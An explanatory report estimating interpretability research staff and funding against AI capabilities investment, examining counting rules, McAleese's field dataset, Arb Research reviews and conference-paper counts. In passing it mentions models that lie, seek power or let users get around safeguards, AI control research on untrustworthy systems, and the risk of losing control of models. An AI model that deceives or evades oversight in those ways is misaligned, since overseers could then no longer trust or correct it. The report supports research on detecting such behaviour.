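# Interpretability research staff and funding compared with investment in AI capabilities

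## What is being compared, and the claims that rest on it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when a program does something odd, someone can usually find the line responsible. The developers of a large AI model instead choose its architecture, training data and training procedure, and the procedure sets billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Interpretability research is needed because, for the most part, nobody can understand those numbers by reading them.

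Capabilities work is the research, engineering and computing meant to make models able to do more. People compare it with interpretability because they worry that developers will build very powerful systems before anyone can check what goes on inside them. The comparison is hard to quantify because no frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) appears to publish an interpretability budget. The figures that do exist come from organisations' own disclosures, press reports and outsiders' estimates.

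Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model answers Austin. It might have absorbed a stock association between the two cities, or it might have worked out the state first. To find out, Anthropic's researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts a person would recognise. They then traced the circuits, or groups of features that act on one another. They found that a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin", so the model does work out the state first. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and watch what changes. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning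 the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Work of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that identifies the specific features and computations that produce a behaviour. It differs from testing, where labs give a model a task and watch what it does. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describe interpretability as looking at the wiring inside the model. Interpretability and testing both belong to technical AI safety, the technical research that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Capabilities work on the same model would try to make it answer harder questions, whether or not anyone understood how it did so.

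### The race

Amodei's essay is also the main statement of the idea that interpretability might lose what he calls "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". In his view, the growing power of models was already well ahead of researchers' ability to look inside a model and diagnose what is wrong with it.

He ultimately wants what he calls an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to get around its safeguards. He said he would bet strongly on the field getting there within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, these systems would arrive three to nine years before the check-up meant to test them.

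Anthropic set itself the nearer goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei does not define "reliably" or "most", so people could disagree about whether the same tools meet the goal. The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean by the end of 2026 or by the end of 2027.

Most of the essay's requests concern people and money. Amodei encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which he says have "some interpretability efforts", to allocate more resources. He says Anthropic is "doubling down" and investing in interpretability startups. He also wants many more academic and independent researchers, and he suggests the field to neuroscientists in particular, since data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He asks governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability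 before a release. He also asks them to restrict chip exports to China, which he thinks could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. He does not ask for public research grants.

He gives no headcount or dollar figure for either interpretability or capabilities. He is also an interested party, because Anthropic competes with the companies he urges to spend more on interpretability. He tells them openly that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which he offers as a reason for them to invest too. The claim may still be right, but the essay cannot serve as evidence of how much anyone spends.

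This argument has led to two claims, both present in early form in the same essay. The first is that interpretability is falling behind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sharpens this claim, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His reason is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), interpretability is one of four areas on which Amodei would spend the time gained. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists how well developers can see inside a model among the factors that decide whether they lose control of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, made a similar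 point in a remark quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He wrote that checking whether models pursue the goals their makers intended is getting very hard and will take new techniques, such as ones built on interpretability, "if we want to keep up".

The other claim is that interpretability is catching up. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the field seemed to be on the verge of solving the problem, and noted that a year earlier researchers could not trace a model's reasoning or pick out millions of concepts inside it. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, went further, arguing in a blog post that researchers had misread neural networks, which may be easier to understand than anyone thought. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the post, gives his example. One neuron in an early image-recognition model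 responded to both cars and cats, which looked like evidence that the network was hopelessly tangled. Cammarata found that the neuron responded to a V shape that cars and cats share. According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch.

### Inputs and results

The race Amodei describes is about what researchers can explain or detect by a certain date, while his remedy is mostly about the people, money and compute that go into the work. A claim about one is evidence for the other only if extra people and money produce extra understanding.

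Inputs have fairly clear units. Analysts count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to a full-time job. Money means spending over a stated period, usually a year, not the funds a startup has raised, which may last several years, or its valuation. Compute means the processing power a lab uses to train, study or run models, and its cost. An input ratio divides the interpretability figure by the matching capabilities figure for the same period. A lab with 10 FTE on interpretability and 200 on capabilities has a staff input ratio of 5 percent.

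"Catching up" can mean raising the ratio of interpretability to capabilities staff or narrowing the gap between them. If a lab with 10 FTE on interpretability and 200 on capabilities grows to 30 and 500, the ratio rises from 5 to 6 percent while the gap widens from 190 people to 470. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a lab has enough interpretability staff. Understanding a model might take far fewer resources than building it, in which case 5 percent could be plenty, or it might take more.

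Results are much harder to measure, because there is no agreed unit of understanding to chart next to headcount. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those numbers, the researchers had found at most 3 percent. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, whom *Media Monitor* also cites, puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at under 0.01 percent. The two figures differ by a factor of 300 but do not conflict, because listing the concepts in a model does not explain how the model uses them.

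Results can also change when staffing and funding do not. Anthropic uses an AI system to label the features that its researchers find, so a team of the same size can label far more of them. If Cammarata is right, a change in how researchers read neurons would help more than many new hires. Similarly, on the capabilities side, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, which a count of employees leaves out.

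### The four choices in a counting rule

Calculating an input ratio first requires a counting rule, which is a stated decision about which people or spending belong to interpretability and which to capabilities work. On the interpretability side, this rule involves four choices.

One question is whether to count only mechanistic work or every kind of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates three threads of research. Some researchers build models that people can follow by design, such as decision trees. Others ask why a model made a single decision, and use methods that attribute it to parts of the input. Mechanistic researchers ask how a model solves a whole class of problems. The boundaries are unclear. LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, varies the input and fits a simpler model to the outputs, without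 examining the original model's internals. A strict definition of interpretability as the study of internal workings would exclude it.

The boundaries of interpretability research also shift over time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's long-term agenda had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more of its effort to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved. A count that included only staff working on full reverse-engineering would show a fall at both labs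 even if nobody had left.

Counting by team name avoids that problem but misses interpretability work done on other teams. Anthropic's *Research* page lists Interpretability and Alignment as separate teams, with 35 and 50 posts respectively. A count by team name would leave out someone on the Alignment team who spent the week studying a model's internal activity.

The next choice is whether to count only safety-motivated work or to include commercial and scientific uses as well. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use opaque models. He also mentions biology, where a model may predict protein data well without biologists understanding why. Sharkey and colleagues add improving training to the goals. Research that improves training is capabilities work too, so a careless count could put the same person on both sides of the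 ratio.

Some people do interpretability research without holding a full-time job in it. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the Anthropic team presents an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Kola Ayonrinde led the project under the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a count of permanent specialists would miss him, though the team published the work as its own. Whether to count such people matters even more outside the labs, since students and part-timers do much of the research at universities. Converting everyone to full-time equivalents (FTE) would put them on a common scale, but it requires knowing people's hours, which employers rarely publish.

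The fourth choice is whether to count compute. Anthropic's *Measurements* treats the allocation of compute as a measure of the resources behind more capable models, which is a good reason to include it. Amodei notes that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. A ratio that counts only staff will therefore tend to overstate interpretability's share of resources.

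An invented lab shows how much these choices matter. It has 100 technical staff. Sixty work full time on capabilities, and 22 do other jobs, such as security. Four full-time specialists trace mechanisms inside the lab's models for safety. Three others work full time on safety by explaining individual decisions without tracing mechanisms. Three more trace mechanisms for commercial customers. The other eight, including a few students, each spend half their time on interpretability, or four FTE in total. Each FTE costs the lab $500,000 a year. The lab spends $3 million a year on compute for interpretability and $270 million on compute for capabilities.

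| Counting rule | Interpretability | Capabilities | Input ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, safety-motivated, full-time specialists | 4 FTE | 60 FTE | 6.7% |
| Also other ways of explaining models | 7 FTE | 60 FTE | 11.7% |
| Also commercial and scientific uses | 10 FTE | 60 FTE | 16.7% |
| Also part-timers and students | 14 FTE | 60 FTE | 23.3% |
| The same 14 FTE in money, with compute | $10 million | $300 million | 3.3% |

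The staff count is three and a half times as high in the fourth row as in the top row, and would be four and a half times as high if each part-timer counted as one person. Adding compute then cuts the ratio to a seventh of what it was. Counting researchers who use any explanation method but have a safety motive gives seven full-time researchers at this lab. Counting those who do mechanistic work for any motive also gives seven, but only four people are on both lists. Changing the rule between years can also distort trends. Comparing a 2021 count under the narrowest rule with a 2026 count under the fourth would show interpretability staff more than tripling even if the lab had hired nobody.

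## Counting researchers at labs, startups and nonprofits

Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers, so anyone counting them has to go organisation by organisation. Stephen McAleese did this for all of AI safety in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which updates his 2022 estimate. He listed 70 technical AI safety organisations and gave each one's founding year, closing year (if it had closed), estimated full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) and a single category, such as "Interpretability", "LLM safety" (safety of large language models) or "Evals" (testing what models can do). The estimates total 629 FTE. Excluding three organisations that closed in 2024 leaves 604 FTE at 67 organisations in 2025.

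All of these numbers are an outsider's estimates. McAleese told a commenter that he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its published research and the people behind it, then made "an intuitive guess". For the frontier labs he worked mainly from their research agendas and outputs, and he tried to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. This method should work well for a group of five people with a team page, but much less well for a lab whose safety researchers are a small part of a large staff.

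McAleese then plotted total FTE for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve, which rises by 21 percent a year. His own estimates for technical AI safety, about 300 FTE in 2022 and 604 in 2025, imply slightly faster growth of 26 percent a year, but some of that rise is due to better searching, which found more organisations the second time. The way he filled in the earlier years creates a separate problem for the 21 percent figure.

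### The ten interpretability groups

McAleese put ten organisations in the interpretability category, all of them still active in 2025.

| Organisation | Founded | Estimated FTE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Tegmark group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
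| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Total | | 122 |

The total of 122 is about a fifth of the 604 FTE in technical AI safety. Anthropic and Goodfire account for 69 of the 122, so an error in either count would affect the total more than errors in the counts for all the small groups. The total includes 17 people in the university groups led by David Bau and Max Tegmark. Most other academics who do interpretability are not included and need a separate count.

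Giving each organisation only one category causes both overcounting and undercounting. Google DeepMind, with 30 FTE, is in the miscellaneous category, and OpenAI, with 15, is under LLM safety, so the total of 122 includes neither lab. Yet both have interpretability teams, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Been Kim runs another interpretability team there.

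All 40 FTE counted for Anthropic are classified as interpretability, but Arb Research lists 13 safety-related teams at the company, and interpretability is only one of them. Others evaluate alignment, stress-test it, or work on the character of Anthropic's models. If 40 is a fair estimate of all Anthropic's technical safety researchers, the number working on interpretability must be well below 40. Alternatively, 40 may be far too low for the whole safety staff but about right for interpretability.

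Excluding Anthropic leaves 82 FTE. Keeping all of Anthropic and adding everyone McAleese counted at Google DeepMind and OpenAI gives 167. The number of interpretability staff at the organisations he listed is probably between the two, unless his estimates for the labs are badly off or many people at other organisations also do interpretability.

In November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture wrote in *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* that at least five organisations were working on the subject: Anthropic, Conjecture itself, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Of these, only Anthropic is in McAleese's interpretability category. He put Conjecture under miscellaneous research and Redwood Research under AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Those categories may well describe what the two organisations do now, but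 because he gave each organisation one category for every year, his interpretability count leaves out the interpretability work they were doing in 2022.

### Rebuilding the earlier years

McAleese's founding dates can be used to calculate a total for each year, since his method gives every organisation its present size from the year it was founded. Anthropic therefore counts as 40 FTE from 2021 onwards. Adding the Bau and Tegmark groups brings the total to 57 in 2022, and Timaeus brings it to 65 in 2023. Six more groups, with 57 FTE between them, bring it to 122 in 2024. No interpretability group has a founding date in 2025, so the total stays at 122. The total therefore grows by about 32 percent a year over the four years.

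This series assumes that each group had its full headcount from the year it was founded, and nearly everything about it follows from that assumption. Anthropic, for example, did not start in 2021 with 40 safety researchers. The jump in 2024 includes all 29 people at Goodfire, as if it had hired them all in its founding year, and the flat line afterwards would mean that no existing group hired anyone in 2025.

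A commenter on McAleese's post noticed the same problem in the figures for the whole field. The commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, while McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high, noting that his data listed Google DeepMind at 30 FTE from its founding in 2010. He suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly, as he had done in 2022, though this would be inaccurate for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

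The second column below applies that alternative to the ten interpretability groups. Anthropic, for example, gains 39 FTE over four years, or 9.75 a year, so it goes from 1 in 2021 to about 11, 21 and 30 in the next three years and 40 in 2025.

| Year | Present size from founding | Steady growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
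| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

Both columns use the same organisations, founding dates and 2025 total, yet from 2022 to 2025 the total grows by an average of about 29 percent a year in the first column and about 110 percent in the second. McAleese's data therefore cannot show how fast interpretability has grown, because the growth rate depends almost entirely on an assumption about the size of young organisations. The same assumption affects his 21 percent growth rate for technical AI safety as a whole, since overstating the early totals makes later growth look too slow.

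Both columns also show no researchers in 2020, which is certainly wrong. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, previously led an interpretability team at OpenAI that was publishing work on circuits inside image-recognition models in 2020. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) recalled leading that team for "a number of years". The team is missing from the data because OpenAI is in a different category.

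### Is the dataset too small?

Several other commenters thought McAleese had counted too few people. One was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that, as far as he knew, each had a few teams working full time on technical safety, but that he could be underestimating them because both had grown so quickly. He also acknowledged that a lab might have many employees who work on safety some of the time, whom his method would miss. Another commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's 30.

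Smaller organisations had similar complaints. McAleese listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, at 10 FTE, but someone who works there estimated 18. An early version of the list also overcounted by including Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate and now lists Apart Research at 30.

In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people had been doing technical AI safety research in 2016, but in 2025 he put the 2016 figure at over 100. A commenter suggested that each time McAleese updates his list, he discovers people who had already been working in the field for years. If that is still happening, his current list is missing people too. Based on past revisions, the commenter thought the present total should probably be 50 to 100 percent higher.

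McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. He had added more organisations, which is what the commenter was describing. But he had also switched from the steady-growth assumption to the present-size one, which raises the estimate for every past year without adding any new people. So some of the revision to 2016 does not reflect undercounting. The 2025 count is a better test because the growth assumption does not affect it. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 FTE for 2025 and he found 604, which is 25 percent more. Some of the extra 120 may be people he overlooked in 2022, and some may be due to faster growth than he expected.

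This makes a 100 percent undercount look like a high estimate, but a possible one, since the Berkeley centre was 80 percent larger than McAleese thought. If the true number of interpretability researchers is 50 to 100 percent higher than the 122 counted, it is between 183 and 244. It is hard to say whether the interpretability groups were undercounted as much as the whole field. Small startups with public team pages are easier to count than university centres, but Anthropic, which makes up a third of the interpretability total, is one of the hardest organisations to count from outside.

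One commenter also observed that technical safety seemed to be growing more slowly than capabilities research, which the commenter suggested was growing 30 to 40 percent a year. McAleese's 21 percent figure is a poor basis for that comparison because his method inflates the early years.

### Team sizes at the labs and startups

These estimates can be checked against the staff counts that organisations publish, but Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published the size of its interpretability team. In a recruitment note in the April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, the team's informal research bulletin, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) wrote that the team had 17 people, had hired ten during 2023, and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. They also estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability worldwide.

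This implies that the team had at most seven people at the start of 2023 if nobody left, and probably fewer, since it was still hiring in early 2024. If some people left, it could have been a little larger. McAleese's method puts Anthropic at 40 in both 2022 and 2024, which is several times the team's size in 2022 and more than twice its size in 2024. Assuming steady growth from one person gives closer estimates of about 11 in 2022 and 30 in 2024, but these are still too high.

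The difference between 17 people in April 2024 and 40 FTE in 2025 could mean that the interpretability team more than doubled, or that McAleese's 40 includes many people who do other safety research. Probably both are partly true. Anthropic was still recruiting interpretability researchers and engineers later on, according to a January 2026 copy of a job advertisement, which did not give the team's current size.

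The estimate of 50 positions by Olah and colleagues is close to the 53 FTE that steady growth gives for 2024, but this is largely a coincidence, because two errors of roughly the same size cancel out. The steady-growth figure includes about 30 people at Anthropic and 23 elsewhere, with none at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, while Olah and colleagues estimate 17 at Anthropic and 33 elsewhere.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not appear to have published figures for their interpretability staff. The available information about Google DeepMind mostly concerns when its teams existed. Conjecture listed it among the organisations working on mechanistic interpretability in November 2022. Nanda was about to join Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team when AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed him in February 2023. The only estimates of the lab's size, McAleese's 30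 FTE and the commenter's 40 or more, cover all of its safety research.

Goodfire, the largest of the startups, does not give a headcount either. It says on its company page that its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers who have built large machine-learning systems. When a researcher leaves Google DeepMind for Goodfire, McAleese's interpretability total goes up by one, although the field has not gained anybody. A professor on leave could easily be counted at both a startup and a university.

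Outsiders' staff estimates can be compared for nonprofits and smaller groups, and those for Timaeus and Simplex agree about as well as could be expected. Arb Research's review first appeared in 2023 as Gavin's *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which listed Timaeus at 10 FTE. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), listed it at "10+?", while McAleese lists 8. For Simplex, McAleese lists 2 and the 2024 review gives a range of 1 to 10.

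EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models and tools, is harder to count. The 2023 review listed about 12 FTE and around 50 part-time volunteers for its interpretability work, and the 2024 review listed 6. McAleese lists 5 for the whole organisation and puts it under LLM safety. If the volunteers each worked four hours a week, they would add about 5 FTE to the 2023 figure, but a headcount would include all 50.

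### Counting by topic

In its review, Arb Research divides the field into research topics and guesses how many FTE work on each, regardless of employer. Because it doesn't assign each organisation to a single category, its totals include researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The totals also include university researchers, so they are broader than McAleese's.

In 2023 Gavin estimated that "80?" FTE were working to reconstruct a model's learned algorithms completely from the bottom up, and named Anthropic, Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI as well as smaller organisations. Apollo Research is another group that McAleese categorised differently, under "Evals". Gavin's figure is uncertain, since the writers warned that the review probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims, and Olah and colleagues estimated only 50 full-time positions in April 2024. Part of the gap may come from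 the units, because an FTE count can include many part-timers.

The 2023 review's other interpretability entries are EleutherAI (12), Timaeus (10), a startup called Leap (5), an individual researcher (1) and about 15 FTE who study models by altering their internal activity. They bring its total to 123, almost identical to McAleese's 122 for 2025. The totals are much more likely to be similar because they count different things than because interpretability did not grow in two years. The 2023 figure includes researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, and McAleese's does not.

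*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed "100+" full-time equivalents (FTE) for mechanistic interpretability, a catch-all category that overlapped with its other entries. In 2025 Arb Research split the subject into 14 topics. The largest, with 100 to 200 FTE, was reverse engineering, or working out what each part of a model computes. Sparse coding, which separates a model's internal activity into individual features, had 50 to 100, as did work on monitoring the concepts inside a model. Activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity, had 20 to 100.

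The estimates for all 14 topics add up to between 384 and 934 FTE, but this total is not a usable headcount because the same people appear under several topics. Nanda is an example researcher for five of them. Two of those five, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", list the same ten names and give the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTE. One of the ten is Dario Amodei, who also runs Anthropic. Arb Research describes its writers as non-specialists who spent about two hours on each entry, and acknowledges that the interpretability categories are not cleanly separated. The estimate of 100 to 200 FTE for reverse engineering is more useful than the total because it covers a single topic.

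An increase from 80 researchers in 2023 to 150 in 2025, the middle of the range for reverse engineering, would be growth of about 37 percent a year. But the definition changed in each edition, and the ranges are so wide that the review's estimates could fit anything from slow growth to more than 50 percent a year.

People inside the field have also given rough totals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin introduced Nanda as someone who had helped mechanistic interpretability grow from "probably a handful of people" five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". In the extracts Wiblin published, Nanda said the field had "fairly recently grown to a couple of hundred people". He was explaining why interpretability still has so much left to do compared with neuroscience, which has had decades and far more researchers, rather than presenting a count. His figure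 presumably includes academics, but it still makes 122 at the organisations on McAleese's list look plausible and 934 look far too high.

### Estimates for each year

Nobody appears to have published a recount for 2026, so any figure for that year is a projection. The evidence for earlier years is enough to give a range. The estimates below cover labs, startups, nonprofits and the Bau and Tegmark groups. From 2022 onwards they are rounded to the nearest ten, which is more precise than the evidence supports.

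The central estimate for 2025 is 137, which is McAleese's 122 plus a third of the 45 FTE he found at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The one-third share is an assumption, but using a fifth or a half would change the total by less than ten. The low estimate of 99 leaves out both labs and assumes that Anthropic's team still numbered only 17. The high estimate of 244 doubles McAleese's 122, based on the commenter's largest correction.

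The central figure for 2023 is the estimate of 50 positions made in April 2024. The figure for 2022 is around 20 people, assuming that Anthropic's team had seven people and made up about a third of the field, as it did in April 2024. For 2020, "a handful" is taken to mean five, with a low estimate of three and a high estimate of ten. The low estimates for 2022 to 2024 come from the steady-growth series. The high estimates for 2021 and 2022 come from McAleese's present-size method. For 2023 the high estimate is the 2023 review's total of 123, and for 2024 it is 167, which includes every safety researcher McAleese found at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

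| Year | Low | Central | High | Basis of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 5 | 10 | "A handful" of people |
| 2021 | 5 | 10 | 40 | Interpolated between 2020 and 2022 |
| 2022 | 10 | 20 | 60 | Anthropic's team, scaled up to the field |
| 2023 | 30 | 50 | 120 | Estimate of full-time positions, April 2024 |
| 2024 | 50 | 80 | 170 | Interpolated between 2023 and 2025 |
| 2025 | 100 | 140 | 240 | Ten groups plus a third of two labs' safety staff |
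| 2026 | 100 | 170 | 320 | Projection: 2025 plus 21 percent |

The range for 2026 runs from the low figure for 2025, assuming no growth, to the high figure for 2025 plus an assumed 32 percent growth.

On the central estimates, interpretability staff grew by about 90 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. This is probably an overestimate, because the 2022 and 2023 figures are based on a count of full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, while the 2025 figure includes everyone at organisations that McAleese classed as interpretability groups. The range of possible growth rates is also much wider than the table might suggest, because the estimates for different years could be wrong in opposite directions. If the high figure for 2022 and the low figure for 2025 are correct, staff grew by only 19 percent a year. If the low figure for 2022 and the high figure for 2025 are correct, staff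 nearly tripled every year.

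## Counting university researchers from papers and training programmes

A list of organisations would miss most academic interpretability researchers outside the Bau and Tegmark groups. A doctoral student may study a model's internal activity in a group that mainly works on something else, and a professor may spend a few months on interpretability between other projects.

Conference papers show how much such lists can miss. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model picked out the safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and the post's writers searched those papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a connection for five of the nine safety papers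 from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026 (16 percent). They think the search missed about a tenth of the connections, which would not change the result much.

Some of the unlinked papers must come from companies that were not on the list, but universities also lead a broader count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks AI research worldwide. In its *AI safety* data for 2019 to 2024, eight of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities or research academies, led by Carnegie Mellon University.

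Instead of listing researchers, one can count them from papers. This means choosing search terms, collecting the matching papers, counting their distinct authors, discounting occasional ones, and converting the rest to FTE.

### Choosing the search terms

A good search term finds most of the relevant papers and few others. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, took terms from summaries of the field and dropped any that were too broad. It searched for "adversarial inputs", for example, but not "distributional shift", which many areas of machine learning use.

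Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" has the opposite problem, because it finds very few papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for the phrase in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) assigned topics to 80,814 papers from five AI conferences, using titles and author-supplied keywords. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Their method would probably miss a paper that traced a model's circuits but described the work in other words.

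Searching for "explainable AI" returns far too many papers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected papers that ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR published in 2023 and 2024 and that mentioned explainability or interpretability, then used a language model to select the 617 that were mainly about explaining models. Only 19 percent of these (about 117) were about mechanistic interpretability. Another 18 percent were about attributing outputs to parts of the input, which some methods, such as LIME, do without looking inside the model.

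| Papers from 2023 and 2024 | Source | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus search for "mechanistic interpretability" | *Unboxing the Black Box* | 32 |
| Topic label at five conferences | Khanbayov and Kurban | 40 |
| Language model's judgement, three conferences | Moshkovitz and colleagues | about 117 |
| All explainability papers, three conferences | Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 |

The largest count is 19 times the smallest and exceeds even the 471 safety papers of every kind that the LessWrong post found at the same three conferences in the same two years. The number of papers that study internal workings is probably between 117 and 617, because 31 percent of the explainability papers were about concept-based explanations. That category includes sparse autoencoders, and some of those papers may not have been counted as mechanistic. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would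 count some papers twice. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them, so the 117 could be off by quite a lot.

### The share of AI papers

ETO's broadest measurement is the least specific to interpretability. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles related to AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. Annual output more than quadrupled over that period but made up only about 2 percent of AI research. A classifier found the articles by imitating the judgements of analysts, who used a definition that ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* calls broad by design. The definition covers explainability, but also robustness, bias and the testing of deployed systems, so the 2 percent is at best an upper limit on interpretability's share.

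A newer count has a separate figure for interpretability. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, 761 (35 percent) were mainly about interpretability, which is 1.1 percent of all papers.

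Silva's classification rules are close to those needed to count interpretability researchers. Silva classifies a paper as interpretability if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies a toy model. Silva puts explanations meant for people affected by a decision under ethics, and explanations of narrow systems under reliability. A looser rule that counted every safety paper analysing a model's internals would give about 820 papers instead of 761.

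The LessWrong post's figure is very similar, at 1.2 percent (657 interpretability papers out of 55,794). This is limited confirmation because the two counts could easily share the same mistakes. Both include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, both relied on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and their categories are almost identical. Both also leave out workshops, preprints and blog posts, such as the *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic's interpretability team.

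Khanbayov and Kurban's topic labels give interpretability's share of papers for each year, although the labels miss many papers. The share works out at 0.11 percent of papers at the five conferences in 2023 and 0.51 percent in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban think the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. When they tested their forecasting method on earlier data, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged went on to surge, so the projection deserves little weight.

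Some of the rise may also come from researchers adopting a fashionable label, or from a technique spreading beyond the people who specialise in it. In an extreme case described in *A genealogy of AI safety*, annual papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's preferences, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because the method had become standard practice in machine learning. If ordinary developers start using interpretability tools to debug their models, paper counts could grow in the same way even if the number of researchers trying to understand how models work stayed the same.

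### A worked example for 2025

Counting researchers from papers requires identifying the distinct authors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did this for safety and ethics together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with 216 keywords, and had a language model check the matches. They left out preprints, partly because the same paper often appears later at a conference. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 different people, or 3.2 people per paper. Only 4,564 of them, or 22 percent, had written two or more of the papers.

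Applying these proportions to Silva's 761 papers gives a rough estimate of university interpretability research in 2025. The figures in the table are rounded at each step.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability papers, 2020 to 2025 | Ten conferences | 761 papers |
| Distinct authors | 3.2 per paper | 2,440 people |
| Authors with two or more papers | 22 percent | 540 people |
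| Still active in 2025 | 85 percent | 460 people |
| At universities | 63 percent | 290 people |
| Full-time equivalents | Half of each person's time | 145 FTE |

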